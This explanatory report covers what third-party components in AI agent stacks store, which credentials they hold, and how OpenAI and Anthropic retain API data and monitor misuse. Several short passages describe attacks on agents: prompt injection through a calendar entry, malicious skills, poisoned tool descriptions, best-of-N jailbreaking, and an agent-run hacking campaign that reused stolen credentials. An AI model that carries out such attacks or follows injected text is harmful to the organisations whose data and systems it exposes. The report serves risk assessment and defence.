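# Supply-chain risk in AI agent stacks: what third-party components store, which credentials they hold and where data goes

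## What an agent stack is made of and who runs each part

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as a search, a database lookup or a reply, receives the result, and repeats this until it finishes a task. The model only produces text, so other software carries out the searches and lookups, and most organisations rent much of that software from other companies. The agent stack is all the software and services an agent needs to run, whoever operates them. Supply-chain risk, broadly defined, is the potential for harm to an organisation from its suppliers and their products. In an agent stack, much of that harm involves data and credentials (the secrets programs use to prove they are allowed access).

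Most descriptions of agents sort the parts by function. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six government cyber agencies in five countries, lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Sorting the parts by operator is more useful for supply-chain questions, and handling a single support ticket can involve many operators.

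### One ticket, step by step

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes that the shop charged her card twice for one order. She gives the order number and says she needs the money back before a hospital stay next week.

Her message arrives in an application that the shop's engineers wrote and run. The application holds the agent's instructions, its list of tools and several credentials. It can keep the ticket for as long as the shop likes. So far the data is inside the shop's data boundary, the set of organisations, systems and places where its owner intends it to stay.

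The application puts the ticket into a prompt and sends it to a gateway, a program between an organisation's applications and several model providers. The gateway routes each request to one provider and holds the API keys for all of them. An API key is a long secret string that identifies an account to a service, and it generally works for anyone who has it until it expires or someone revokes it. The shop runs an open-source gateway on its own server, so no outside company operates this part, though outsiders wrote the code and the shop installs their updates. The gateway handles the full text of every prompt and answer and can log all of it.

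From there the prompt goes to the model provider, the company that runs the language model. The provider receives the ticket, the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the available tools, and it recognises the shop's account by the API key. Whether it keeps a copy depends on the features in use and the contract. Before replying to the customer, the model outputs a request to search the shop's refund policy.

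That search runs in a vector database, which a specialist vendor hosts and the application accesses with another API key. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The shop has already split its policies and old tickets into passages and stored an embedding of each one. To search, the application has an embedding model, often run by a model provider, convert the question into numbers too, and the database returns the passages whose numbers are closest. The database keeps copies by design, usually of the text as well as the numbers, so the old tickets put other customers' complaints in the vendor's storage. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that when companies synchronise files with ChatGPT, OpenAI stores the extracted passages in addition to the search index.

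Next the agent needs the customer's payment history, which it gets through a connector, software that lets an agent read from or act in another service. The shop's connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents find and call outside tools. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a host, here the shop's application, that runs one client for each server. A server can sit on the same machine or anywhere on the internet. A small software company hosts the server the shop uses, and a larger vendor runs the customer database behind it, so one lookup passes through two outside firms. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical MCP deployment as more than a simple two-party interaction, with authorization that may cross organisational boundaries.

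An administrator at the shop approved the connection months ago through OAuth, which lets a user or administrator give one service permission to act in another without sharing a password. This permission is called a grant, and its scopes limit what the service may do there. To use the grant, the service presents an access token, a string that usually works for anyone who holds it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets an access token. The client first calls the server without a token, and the server rejects the request and indicates which authorization server to use. The client then opens an approval page in a browser. Once the administrator approves, the client receives an access token, sometimes with a refresh token for getting new access tokens later. The client then attaches the access token to every request.

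An MCP server must accept only tokens meant for itself and must not pass other tokens along. This keeps a token for one service from working in another. The connector company therefore needs a separate credential for the customer database, which can stay valid after the shop cancels its own token for the connector. These rules apply only where the developers chose to support authorization, which is optional in MCP. Servers that run locally over standard input and output take their credentials from the environment, that is, from settings on the machine.

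Under the architecture rules, a server receives only the context it needs and the full history stays with the host, so the connector should learn little about the conversation. But the model writes the contents of each call. If the lookup tool has a field for the reason for the request, the model may well put the hospital stay there. The shop then depends on how the connector company handles that information. OpenAI tells its own customers that data in a call to a custom MCP server leaves OpenAI's trust boundary, and that OpenAI does not control what the developer stores or for how long.

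Once it has the payment history, the agent loads a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. A shop engineer downloaded this one, which covers payment disputes, from a public registry. No outside company operates it. The instructions go into the prompt, and any scripts run on the shop's machines, where they can use any credentials accessible there. *MalSkills* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, lists file access, shell commands and network requests among the actions a skill may trigger. So although a skill has no storage of its own, one with network access can send a copy of the ticket anywhere.

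The model has now run four times. It requested the policy search, then the payment history, then the skill, and finally wrote the reply. If the application resends the whole conversation for each run, as is common, the ticket has passed through the gateway to the model provider four times, the policy passages three times and the payment history twice.

Finally, the application sends a trace to a hosted tracing service so that engineers can later find out why the agent answered as it did. A trace is a step-by-step record of an agent's run, often including prompts, tool calls and results. The application authenticates with an API key issued by the tracing vendor, and the vendor stores the trace. This gives the vendor a more complete record of the ticket than any other outside company in the chain receives. Traces are also becoming easier to link across systems. In its post on the release candidate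 for the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that fixed names for the tracing fields let one trace follow a tool call from the host through the MCP server to whatever that server calls.

These vendors use other companies, called sub-processors, to handle their customers' personal data. One example is the cloud host that the tracing service runs on. Vendors commonly publish lists of the sub-processors they have engaged, and OpenAI links to its own. The furniture shop chose its connector company itself, so that company will not appear on the model provider's list, even though it receives data when the model calls the connector.

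### Compromise and ordinary behaviour

The ticket could leave the shop's data boundary through a compromise or through ordinary behaviour. In a compromise, a component is malicious from the start or an attacker takes it over. For example, someone could slip code into a gateway update and collect the provider keys. In ordinary behaviour, a component works as designed, with no attacker involved, but keeps or forwards data that its user did not mean to share. For example, the tracing vendor stores the sentence about the hospital stay because it stores every prompt.

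Official definitions differ on whether both count. One definition in *supply chain risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. Another covers any potential for harm from "security risks from suppliers, their supply chains, and their products or services", without mentioning an adversary. A strict reader could still object that a log the vendor documents is a question of privacy law, not a security risk.

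It helps to consider ordinary behaviour and compromise together because a component's ordinary behaviour determines how much a later compromise exposes. If the tracing service deletes traces after a week, an attacker who breaks in finds only a week of tickets. The remedies differ, however. After a compromise, the shop revokes keys and removes the bad component, whereas ordinary behaviour calls for a changed setting, a different contract or less data in the prompt.

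Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in their survey of MCP, *Systematization of Knowledge*. Under confidentiality, they separate theft through malicious or spoofed servers from accidental leakage, as when an over-broad tool brings private data into the model's context or into logs. They also warn that the distinction blurs, and some cases are indeed hard to classify. A tool with a bug, for instance, may leak data with no attacker present and without working as designed.

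Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, is harder to attribute to one part of the stack. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations describes a demonstration that used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The attacker controlled only the text of the entry. The danger came from the combination, so a company that checked each vendor separately would miss it. For the same reason, the post treats risk as a property of the whole session and not of any one server.

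### Why agents widen both

Most of this exposure is familiar, but agents make it larger and harder to determine in advance. Web shops handed customer data to hosted vendors long before language models, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks.

One cause is that customers write to the agent in free text. A conventional refund form has separate fields for the order number and the amount. A developer decides before launch which vendor receives each field, and a reviewer can check that decision in the code. The agent, however, passes on whatever the customer typed. Her remark about the hospital went to the model provider, the tracing service and perhaps the connector, with no field name to mark it as health information for a filter to remove. The agencies add that agent systems are attractive targets because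 they gather prompts, company documents and the API keys for connected tools in one place.

Agents also hold standing permissions. Their credentials keep working after staff go home, and they tend to give access to every customer's record, because nobody knows which customer will write next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its ticket-handling agent and grants broad access at start-up without a thorough review. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on its cached authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

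OpenAI reduces this exposure by keeping credentials out of prompts, which makes it harder for an attacker to get the model to reveal them. An attacker who can steer the agent can still misuse a token without seeing it. Permissions can also grow, because enabling all of a ChatGPT app's read actions also enables any that the app gains later, unless the administrator chooses to review new ones first.

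Agents differ most from ordinary software in that they load tools and instructions at run time. A conventional developer can pick a version of a library, test it and ship that version. *SOK*, a taxonomy of attacks on agent supply chains, describes a shift from build-time artifacts to dependencies that the agent encounters while running. MCP is designed for run-time loading. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests the server's current list of tools, which may change over time, and the model picks from it using descriptions that the server supplies. A supplier can therefore change what the agent does by editing a tool's description. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

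The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions. This works well for code the shop installs, but less well for a remote connector, because its operator can change the program without changing its address. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, gives agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities their own entry in its top-ten list for agents because, it says, attackers can easily poison components at run time.

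Skills add a further difficulty because they can state their dependencies in plain prose. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these dependencies and applies it to more than 1.43 million skills. The paper describes the dependencies' identities, versions and origins as largely implicit, and reports that known malicious skills were still present in the supply chains of other skills. The engineer who downloaded the payment-dispute skill could read every line and still not know which version of a package it will fetch next month.

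The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification relies mainly on human review to address these risks. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". But an agent that answers tickets overnight runs without anyone watching, which is probably why the shop bought it.

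## What OpenAI's API keeps from an agent request

The model provider receives the furniture shop's entire ticket several times, so the provider's storage rules determine much of what the shop leaves in other companies' systems. OpenAI publishes those rules for its API, the interface through which programs send requests to its models. OpenAI says it has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in. This policy does not limit how long OpenAI keeps the data. OpenAI divides the data into two kinds and has different retention rules for each.

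By default, OpenAI logs requests to almost every API feature to detect misuse. These abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as the output of an automated classifier. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Application state is data that OpenAI stores because a feature needs it, such as a file uploaded once so that later requests can refer to it. OpenAI keeps some application state for ten minutes and some with no time limit. The two kinds of stored data follow separate retention schedules, and the customer's remark about her hospital stay can be stored as both.

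### Retention by feature

Each type of API request has its own address, or endpoint, and its own retention rule. The table covers the features an agent is most likely to use, as OpenAI documented them in November 2026. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, covered in the last column, a provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering, with listed exceptions.

| Feature | What OpenAI stores as application state | How long the state lasts | Abuse-monitoring log | Eligible for ZDR |
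|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses (model requests, with or without tools) | The exchange, including tool calls | At least 30 days by default; nothing if the developer turns storage off | Up to 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| Background mode (slow Responses requests) | The response, so that the application can collect it later | About 10 minutes, or longer if the response is also saved | Up to 30 days | One of the exceptions under Responses |
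| Prompt caching | An encrypted numerical form of recent prompts | Up to 24 hours | Same as the request | One of the exceptions under Responses |
| Conversations | Messages, tool calls and tool results | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Agents | The state of each session | Until deleted | Up to 30 days | No |
| Files | The uploaded file | Until deleted, or until an expiry date the customer sets | Up to 30 days | No |
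| Vector stores | Passages from files and their embeddings | Until deleted, then up to 30 days more | Up to 30 days | No |
| Embeddings | Nothing | Not applicable | Up to 30 days | Yes |

The Responses row is the easiest to misread because OpenAI's table lists its application state as "None, see below for exceptions", but the first exception is the default setting. Unless the developer sets `store` to false, OpenAI saves the response for 30 days, and the customer's staff can view it on a dashboard. The saved copy must also include the input, because a later request can continue the exchange with only the response's identifier.

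Attaching a response to a saved conversation removes the 30-day limit. A developer might well do this for a support agent so that returning customers don't have to repeat themselves, and OpenAI would then keep their tickets until someone deletes them.

The Agents API keeps more, because OpenAI runs the agent's loop as well as the model and stores each session so that work can resume. According to OpenAI's *Agents API*, zero data retention is not available for the service, even to customers who provide their own sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs commands). Deleting a session removes it from the API, but OpenAI says physical cleanup may continue afterwards.

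A vector store is OpenAI's hosted form of a vector database. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval*, it splits files by default into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each chunk after the first repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. A 40,000-token file therefore becomes 99 chunks totaling 79,200 tokens. The store holds nearly all of the file's text twice, and OpenAI also has the original file.

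OpenAI's *Delete file* describes a command that deletes a file and removes it from every vector store. The command in OpenAI's *Delete vector store file* removes the file from only one store and keeps the original. If an engineer uses the second command to answer a customer's erasure request, the text will disappear from the agent's searches, perhaps after a short delay, but OpenAI will still have the file.

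OpenAI keeps most uploaded files until someone deletes them, but a customer can set an expiry date at upload. Customers can also set a vector store to expire 1 to 365 days after its last activity, though a store that a support agent searches every day will never expire.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR

Two settings reduce what OpenAI keeps, and customers need OpenAI's approval to use either. They apply through the sales team, accept additional requirements and take responsibility for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

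Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs for every endpoint, except for image and file inputs in rare cases. It does not change how OpenAI stores application state, so the shop could keep using every feature, but OpenAI would still save its responses for 30 days.

Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps the same content out of the logs and also doesn't save responses, treating `store` as false even when a request sets it to true. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request.

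A company without approval can reduce what is stored by setting `store` to false, but its engineers must do this in every request, and the abuse-monitoring log remains. Mistakes are still possible with approval, because administrators can set the controls for each project, and choosing "None" turns them off for that project.

ZDR also has gaps that administrators cannot close. The endpoints marked "No" in the table can still store application state for a customer with ZDR. A company can therefore truthfully tell its auditor that it has zero data retention with OpenAI while OpenAI still stores three years of its uploaded files.

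OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material. Whatever the customer's settings, it keeps any image that its classifier flags, including those flagged by mistake, so that a person can review it. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind.

ZDR does not cover data sent to a remote MCP server, where the server operator's retention policy applies. OpenAI describes its MCP tool as compatible with ZDR and leaves it to the customer to check that policy.

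It is less clear how OpenAI treats metadata. Both settings remove "customer content" from the logs, but OpenAI makes no equivalent promise about the classifier outputs that the logs may also contain. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw either setting for particular models, and it is introducing Private Safety Processing, a form of automated monitoring designed to work alongside ZDR.

### One ticket, copy by copy

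Suppose the furniture shop has moved its search index to OpenAI and lets OpenAI's API call the connector directly. On 1 December 2026 an engineer uploads one file with the refund policy and a year of old tickets, and adds it to a vector store. That evening the customer sends the message about the double charge.

The application sends one Responses request. The shop has turned off the approval that OpenAI requires by default before sharing data with a remote MCP server, and has left every other setting at its default. The model searches the vector store, requests the payment history from the connector and writes the reply.

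| Copy | Who holds it | Deletion date, default settings | Deletion date, ZDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket and reply in the abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI | By 31 December 2026 | Not kept |
| Ticket, reply and connector exchange in the saved response | OpenAI | 31 December 2026 at the earliest | Not kept |
| Any content from the upload in the abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI | By 31 December 2026 | Not kept |
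| Encrypted prompt cache | OpenAI | By 2 December 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Uploaded file | OpenAI | None | None |
| Chunks and embeddings in the vector store | OpenAI | None | None |
| What the model sent to the MCP server | Connector company | Set by that company | Set by that company |
| Any record of the lookup in the customer database | Database vendor | Set by that vendor | Set by that vendor |

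In the first two rows, 31 December is the latest date by which OpenAI deletes the log, because it keeps logs for up to 30 days. It may keep the saved response past that date, because the data-controls documentation gives the retention period as "at least 30 days", although OpenAI's guide to conversations gives it as 30 days.

The saved response also includes the arguments the model sent to the connector and everything the connector returned. OpenAI therefore keeps a copy of the customer's payment history, which came from another vendor's database, for a month. OpenAI does not store the shop's access token or include it in the saved response, so the application has to send the token again with every request.

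With ZDR on, OpenAI never makes the copies it would otherwise have deleted around the end of the month. Apart from the one-day cache, the copies that remain have no fixed deletion date. They are also larger, because the uploaded file contains a year of earlier complaints from other customers. ZDR therefore protects those customers far less than the one who wrote on 1 December.

Only the shop can set a deletion date for the file and the vector store. If it deletes both on 1 February 2027, the vector store should be off OpenAI's servers by 3 March, given OpenAI's stated 30-day delay. Until then, the shop can use OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management to encrypt application state with keys that the shop manages in its own cloud account. This gives the shop some control over who can read the data but does not shorten retention. None of these measures affects the copies in the shop's application,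 gateway or tracing service.

### What a data region covers

OpenAI lets customers choose among ten regions for storing their data, and they may want this control if they have legal duties in one country. The choice applies to a whole project or, in some cases, to a single request. It does not change how long OpenAI keeps the data.

In the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI can store customer content in the region and, for the models and endpoints it lists, run the model there too. In the other seven regions, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it stores customer content locally but may process it elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. Every region outside the United States also requires prior approval for abuse-monitoring controls, so a British shop needs that approval before it can choose UK storage. The Agents API supports only the United States.

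OpenAI's data residency promise covers only customer content. OpenAI classifies account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and other metadata as system data, which it uses to run the service and may store or process outside the chosen region. Usage statistics alone might reveal when a hospital's agent was busiest.

Developers often give the model a schema, a template that sets the format of its answer, including field names and permitted values. OpenAI treats the schema as system data, which its regional promise doesn't cover. If the shop's refund schema listed "hospital stay" as a permitted reason, the promise wouldn't cover that phrase, though it would cover a customer's own words on the same subject.

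A customer's choice of region also doesn't apply to companies that OpenAI does not run. If the customer has chosen Europe, OpenAI processes and stores data there, but data it sends to an MCP server goes wherever that server is. If the connector company's server is in Ohio, the order number and anything else in the call go to Ohio. Data also leaves the region when it is sent to the customer's own systems or users elsewhere.

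### The same questions at Anthropic

Anthropic's retention rules for its Claude models are similar, with a few differences that matter for agents. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for longer-lived features, special agreements, enforcement of its usage policy and legal requirements. Its developer page, *API and data retention*, goes further and says conversation content is not retained by default, except for certain models. A customer who needs a firm deletion date would do better to rely on the contract than on either page.

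Anthropic handles files much as OpenAI does. It keeps an uploaded file until the customer deletes it or it expires, and ZDR does not apply to it. Anthropic says its API does not block ZDR customers from using ineligible features, and that ZDR does not cover the data involved when they do. Its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, is also ineligible and keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them.

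Structured outputs, Anthropic's name for answers that follow a schema, remain available under ZDR. Anthropic does not store the prompt or the answer, but it caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, so a schema in constant use would stay cached. Anthropic warns health-care customers not to put patient information in schemas, because the cached copies lack the protections that prompts and answers receive.

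OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they treat connectors. Both exclude whatever a third party stores from ZDR, but Anthropic also excludes its own MCP connector, the feature that lets its API call a remote server, and keeps that data under its standard policy. Under ZDR, the payment-history lookup would leave a copy at the connector company if the shop used OpenAI, and at both the connector company and Anthropic if it used Claude with the MCP connector. The shop could avoid the copy at Anthropic by having its own application call the connector company's server, as it did originally, and pass the result to the model in an ordinary request.

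When its safety systems flag inputs or outputs, Anthropic may also keep them for up to two years, even under ZDR. Under its standard terms, it may keep their safety scores for up to seven years. Under ZDR, it still keeps safety classifier results for unflagged traffic. As at OpenAI, customers need approval for ZDR. Anthropic grants it separately for each organisation, so a company that opens a second account for a new team has to ask again.

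Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider, and the product they choose determines which company is the data processor, the one that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The cloud provider is the processor for Amazon Bedrock and for the version of Claude that Google manages on Google Cloud, and its retention rules apply. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, for the version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Knowing that a company uses Claude through AWS or Google Cloud is therefore not enough to tell who holds its prompts.

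It is less clear whose retention policy applies on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic names itself as the data processor for Foundry, but in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, it refers Foundry customers to Microsoft's retention policies. Foundry customers should ask both companies about retention.

### When a court suspends deletion

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to keep data longer when the law requires it. That exception can be broad. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, and the Times and other publishers accused OpenAI of destroying evidence by automatically deleting chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the order to June.

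The order covered many more people than those suspected of copying articles. It applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without a ZDR agreement, according to an OpenAI statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order seriously invaded privacy and forced the company to break its own privacy policies. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it an "overreach".

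ZDR mattered here because a preservation order applies to data that a company stores and would later delete, and under ZDR there is no stored prompt or reply to preserve. Modified Abuse Monitoring would probably have protected customers less, because it leaves saved responses in place and OpenAI's statement named only ZDR as an exemption for API customers.

OpenAI's continuing obligation to preserve data ended as of 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations that the court approved on 9 October (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this requirement did not apply to data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom,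 and that OpenAI would also continue to preserve the output of certain agreed accounts.

For a customer on default settings, the order's effect depended on dates and geography. If an American shop's agent had answered a ticket on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted the reply from its abuse-monitoring log by 1 July. The order required OpenAI to keep it, and the October agreement did not lift that requirement. The agreement would have lifted it for a reply sent the same day by a British shop to a British customer. A reply written anywhere on 1 October would have followed the ordinary deletion schedule, unless it came from one of the agreed accounts. OpenAI added in a 22 October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding the retention of a specific set of user data from April to September.

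Willison considered the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI, since paying API customers might move to a provider whose retention policy a court had not overridden. That was a fair description of the market in June 2025. However, moving to another provider that stores prompts would not remove the risk, because that provider could receive a similar order even if the customer was not a party to the case and had done nothing wrong.

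The parties also disagreed about how many ChatGPT conversations the plaintiffs could examine. OpenAI argued that a sample of 20 million was statistically valid and that a larger search would be disproportionate. According to press reports, Judge Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to produce the 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

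## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its alternatives

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, including for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) and customers who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic chose to lengthen retention, whereas OpenAI kept data longer in 2025 because a court ordered it to.

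The rule applies to Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models it considers a substantial step up in capability and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026. Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are open only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are generally available. Each Fable model uses the same underlying model as the Mythos model of the same number, with extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology.

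The rule mainly affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) and wanted the new models. Anthropic did not change the terms for older models, so customers with ZDR could keep it by staying on those models. The rule changed little for customers without ZDR, because Anthropic already stored their data.

### What customers had to reconfigure

The storage location of retained data depends on how the customer buys Claude. The table is based on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A workspace is a subdivision of an Anthropic account with its own settings.

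| Route | Who holds the retained data | What a ZDR customer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform (Anthropic's own API) | Anthropic | Turn on retention for each workspace that will use the models |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The same |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Enable retention in Bedrock |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | Enable retention in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated, though Anthropic is the data processor | Use a separate Azure subscription without ZDR |
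| Claude Code through Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Have the account's primary owner change the setting, or set up a separate test organisation |

A customer with ZDR had to take one of these steps before using a Covered Model, so an engineer could not end zero retention by typing a new model name into the gateway. But Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace where Covered Models are accessible, so if the furniture shop turned on retention in its only workspace to try Fable 5, it would apparently lose ZDR for the older models there too. Using a second workspace for Fable 5 avoids this, because the other workspaces keep their settings.

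Anthropic gives the retention period as 30 days in one description and "at least 30 days" in the other. A ticket that Fable 5 answered on 9 June would have stayed in storage until at least 9 July, and longer if one of Anthropic's usual exceptions applied.

### Why Anthropic wanted the logs

Under ordinary ZDR, automated classifiers can check only one request at a time. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks.

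OpenAI agrees about the problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Taken alone, either conversation could be ordinary research.

A provider could instead delete the text and keep only the classifier's scores. That might be enough to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, since hundreds of suspicious scores from one account form a pattern. It would work badly in a case like Houze's example, where two conversations each score as harmless and only the text connects them.

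Customers also have an interest in this kind of detection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A thief with the furniture shop's API key sends requests that each look normal, and the shop may notice only when the bill arrives. Agents can also run attacks with little human help. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

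The argument supports keeping data for some time but doesn't establish that the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never claims the detection requires 30 days. An attacker who spread the work over two months might also defeat a 30-day log.

By default, Anthropic staff cannot read retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access, while other customers have to rely on Anthropic's account of who has opened their conversations.

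In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic said the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

### What regulated customers objected to

Many of the companies that Anthropic consulted accepted the security argument but still found the models difficult to use. Anthropic attributes part of the difficulty to paperwork. For example, a bank that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. It must also apply its internal rules on storing and auditing such data to the vendor.

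The other difficulty was that an approved reviewer at Anthropic is still an outsider, however good the access log. Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold non-public information and drug companies hold safety reports, and many of these firms operate under rules on who may see that material. They already have staff with the training and clearance to review it.

In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributes Anthropic's policy change in September to this pushback. By then OpenAI had offered a competing proposal. Both companies proposed to keep the text temporarily but move it out of the provider's possession.

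### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. The technical details were not public at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI later published an implementation guide, which the AI consultancy Convective summarises in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

Suppose the furniture shop uses the system with ZDR. The model answers a ticket, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check that exchange alone. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checking, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the shop's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.

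OpenAI's automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The shop receives the full alert, and its own staff investigate. They can send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal.

With customer-managed keys turned on, OpenAI cannot decrypt a record using its own key alone. The software still has to read the text to compare exchanges, so the privacy promise covers only access by OpenAI's personnel. OpenAI has also been developing a version that stores the content on its own infrastructure under keys the customer controls.

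### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. One group it consulted was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security calls the customers a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller companies need.

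With EFS, the shop's prompts and outputs go into a storage account that the shop controls, with its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logging. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of a leaked credential.

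When the systems find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The shop's security team collects it from storage or through an API and can feed it into the software it uses for other security alerts. The team then looks up the conversations itself, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read them.

A customer can separately choose to use its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. A company could therefore truthfully say it uses EFS without having all three, so anyone checking a vendor should ask which ones it has turned on.

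| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses it |
| What goes into storage | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Prompts and outputs in general |
| Who holds the keys | Customer-managed keys available | Customer, if it chooses this |
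| What reaches the provider's staff | Category and severity of an alert | No conversation content |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert | Customer |
| Who pays | Presumably the customer, for its own storage | Anthropic charges nothing, and the customer pays its cloud provider |

Under EFS, the cloud provider bills for reads, writes and data transfer as well as storage. Staff will probably cost many customers more because, as Help Net Security observes, the customer now has to run the alert queue. A large bank already has people for this, but the furniture shop may have one engineer who also maintains the website.

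Sending the flag to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, but less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's design addresses this by giving OpenAI an alert it can act on. Anthropic has been less specific about what it learns from a Safety Case, but it screens organisations before they can use EFS.

### OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI presented its system as a way to keep offering ZDR where a rival had stopped. But its terms let it make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers, with advance written notice. OpenAI sets out two arrangements for those customers.

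Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores customer content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. People at OpenAI may review this content only if the law requires it. OpenAI says its Decisions API follows the same policy as Responses, and it describes the material retained for Decisions as flagged content and a sample of requests. The terms specify no reason that OpenAI must have before moving a customer to Private Retention.

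Safety Retention has a higher threshold. OpenAI may impose it if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. Retention of other content does not change, so OpenAI might store less text from a customer under Safety Retention than from one under Private Retention, but its staff may read the flagged content.

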